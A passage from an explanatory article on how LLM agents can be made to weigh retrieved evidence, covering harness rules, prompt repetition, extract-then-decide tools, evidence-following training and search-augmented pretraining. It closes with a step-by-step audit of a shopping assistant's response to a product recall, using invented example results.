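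The rule is less useful for models that already read. At medium reasoning effort, it changed accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points, with 100 questions from each set. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it turned eight correct answers into wrong ones, all in runs that reached the step limit. Developers can check their logs for how often an assistant answers without opening anything, and switch the rule on only if this is common.

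READ-GATE guarantees that the model opens a passage but not that the passage influences the answer.

### Repeating the question

In a long run, the user's question comes before everything the model retrieves. Walters and colleagues therefore had the harness repeat the full prompt after each page the model opened. They reran 157 failed attempts at a task in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts, and 41 (26%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 1 in 22 for Gemma 4 31B to 4 in 7 for the same model with extended reasoning.

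Repeating a prompt takes very little extra compute, so even a modest gain would be worth having. But the researchers reran only the failures. Some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt with the prompt unchanged, and repeating the prompt might have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Rerunning every case both with and without the repeated prompt would measure the net benefit.

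### Making the agent act on its own verdict

The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested kept searching even after repeatedly calling the results useless. The researchers tried telling them the stopping rule, charging for each search, and showing them a running count of useless results. None of these changes reliably made the agents stop in response to the evidence.

The researchers then had the harness enforce the rule. After five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer. Across six patterns of tool failure and recovery, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and those of the four open models rose by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points. The rule also did 1.1 to 2.9 points better than a control that stopped agents at random, so part of the gain probably came from forcing an earlier answer and part from stopping at the right time.

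Telling the four open models their action limit raised success about as much as the rule did for three of them, and more for the fourth. But the smaller models then tended to wait for the limit, and their success did not improve when the researchers doubled it. With the enforced rule, agents stopped at the same point under either limit.

This remedy restores the influence of the agent's verdict, but not that of the retrieved text. It helps when the tool has failed and the agent can answer from memory. But if the next search would have worked, the agent misses its result, so developers would have to choose a threshold that suits their tools.

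### Letting software make the final step

With extract-then-decide, a model can still disregard the answer it extracted. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested how often models disregard intermediate results that should determine their decision. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false and then adding up the points. The researchers changed one mark and asked for the total again. The correct total followed from simple arithmetic, so they knew what a model would answer if it used the marks.

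They tested twelve open models on four such tasks. The table shows the average share of answers that agreed with the model's own intermediate result, and then with the edited one.

| Task | Agreed with own result | Agreed with edited result |
|---|---|---|
| Grading with a checklist | 63% | 58% |
| Checking a claim with yes-or-no questions | 70% | 55% |
| Checking a statement against a table | 29% | 48% |
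| Predicting a program's output from its steps | 46% | 30% |

The paper emphasises a different comparison, between how often the model agreed with its own result and how often it agreed both before and after the edit. The gap is around 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks. But any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to succeed twice. A model that adds up wrongly at random 30% of the time would agree 70% of the time once and 49% of the time twice, which is a 21-point gap even if it never ignores an edit.

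The table is a fairer comparison, and it shows a substantial drop on two tasks. The drop is clearest for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on the programming task, where it agreed with its own list of steps 74% of the time but with the edited list only 17% of the time. The model could work out the output from the program itself, and it apparently did so instead of using the list.

Somov and colleagues then moved the final step into a tool, which calculated the score from the checklist the model had to pass to it. For most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 3 points. This drop is partly a result of the design, because the researchers counted the tool's output as the answer and the model could not overrule it. Two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on the grading task because they often passed the checklist to the tool incorrectly.

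For the school's assistant, the equivalent would be a field recording whether a current recall covers each heater. Software would then remove every heater marked "yes". The model would no longer have to weigh a recall against price and reviews, although it could still fill in the field incorrectly. This remedy suits firm rules, but it doesn't help much with a recall that covers only older heaters, because nobody has a formula for how much that should count against a new one.

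### Training models to follow the evidence

Prompts were less reliable at making models follow the edited results. When Somov and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to treat the intermediate result as the most authoritative evidence, the model agreed with it both before and after the edit in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%. On the claim-checking task, the share fell from 31% to 21%.

They also trained the model to prefer answers that followed an edited result over answers that ignored it. This raised the share to 73% for grading. For claim-checking, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but the share that followed both versions stayed about the same, at 29%. A model can therefore become much more accurate without becoming more responsive to changes in its evidence. (Training for self-attribution has a different aim, which is to improve a model's account of what influenced it.)

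A more ambitious approach is to teach a model to use search results from the beginning. Most models learn to search only after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to continue ordinary text. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, added search queries and results to the pretraining documents. A document might mention Dante, then contain a query about him and some retrieved sentences, and then continue with his date of birth. The model learned to write the queries and predict the rest of the document, but not to reproduce the search results.

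To see whether this made retrieved text more influential, the researchers took 1,000 facts from the training documents and edited the supporting evidence to give a false value. One passage said that Albert Einstein was born in 1889, when the right year is 1879. They measured the model's preference as:

preference = log P(original value) − log P(false value)

The number is positive when the model favours 1879 and negative when it favours 1889. True evidence should raise it and false evidence should lower it. Both kinds of evidence moved the number further in search-trained models than in ordinary models that had used the same amount of computing.

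This is direct evidence that search results have greater influence, but weaker memory may explain some of the effect. Search results took up part of the training budget, so the largest search-trained model processed 64 billion tokens of ordinary documents, compared with almost 100 billion for its counterpart. Search-trained models also did worse when they had to answer without search results. A model with a weaker memory of Einstein's birth year would probably be more likely to accept a different year from a retrieved document.

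The models were tiny by current standards, with between 360 million and 3.3 billion parameters, and the advantage seems to shrink with size. After further training that included many searches, the 400-million-parameter model answered 16.8% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 12.5% for its counterpart, but at 3.3 billion parameters both scored 21.7%. Those tests used a fixed collection of web documents, and scores were higher with live web search.

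The training also made the models more likely to follow false evidence. That could make a recommender worse if it reads pages written by sellers. The agents that repeated the output of corrupted tools already gave retrieved information too much weight.

### Auditing a deployed recommender

A developer who tries any of these remedies needs to check that the assistant now responds to relevant information without overreacting to irrelevant information. The controls from earlier sections are enough for this check on the school's assistant and its H2 recommendation.

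1. Save a real run in which the search returned the recall notice, including all the text that entered the context. If the notice never entered the context, the problem is access, and the developer should fix that first.
2. Before running any tests, ask product-safety experts how far different recalls should lower the H2's rating.
3. Write replacements for the notice, all of the same length. They should include five neutral paragraphs, a recall of a toaster, a recall of older H2s with a plug that Tarnwick has since changed, and a recall of every H2. Edit any other mention of the recall to match.
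4. Replay the run from the point where the notice arrives, once for each replacement, using saved pages so that a later search can't bring back the original notice. Repeat each replay ten times.
5. Do the same with ten irrelevant paragraphs to find the noise floor.
6. In separate calls, ask whether Tarnwick has recalled the H2, both with and without the notice.

This takes 180 replays for one product, since there are eight replacements and ten irrelevant paragraphs. Suppose the noise floor runs from −2 to +3, and the assistant answers the recall question correctly only when the notice is present. The table shows invented results as changes from the average rating with the neutral paragraphs. The last column is for a version of the assistant that uses extract-then-decide.

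| Replacement | Change the experts accept | Original assistant | With extract-then-decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster recall | Within the noise floor | −1 | −2 |
| Older H2s only | −5 to −15 | −2 | −29 |
| Every H2 | −40 or lower | −9 | −55 |

The original assistant responds to a recall of every H2, since −9 is outside the noise floor, but it responds far too little. Extract-then-decide fixes that, but the assistant now marks the H2 down heavily for a fault that Tarnwick has corrected. An auditor who tested only the most serious recall would have approved the change. The developer might next revise the question to include which manufacturing dates the recall covers, then repeat the audit and measure the noise floor again.

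The auditor should also record whether the assistant still recommends the H2, because a lower rating may not change the advice. If a recall of every H2 should cut the chance of a recommendation from 70% to 10%, about a dozen runs of each version will usually be enough to detect the difference. Results for one heater are weak evidence about other products, so the auditor would repeat the test on a range of them and pool the results.

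These replays begin after the search has returned the notice, so they can't show whether the assistant would have opened it. To test this, the auditor can include the notice in the results of a fresh search and count how often the assistant opens the page or receives the essential fact in a snippet.
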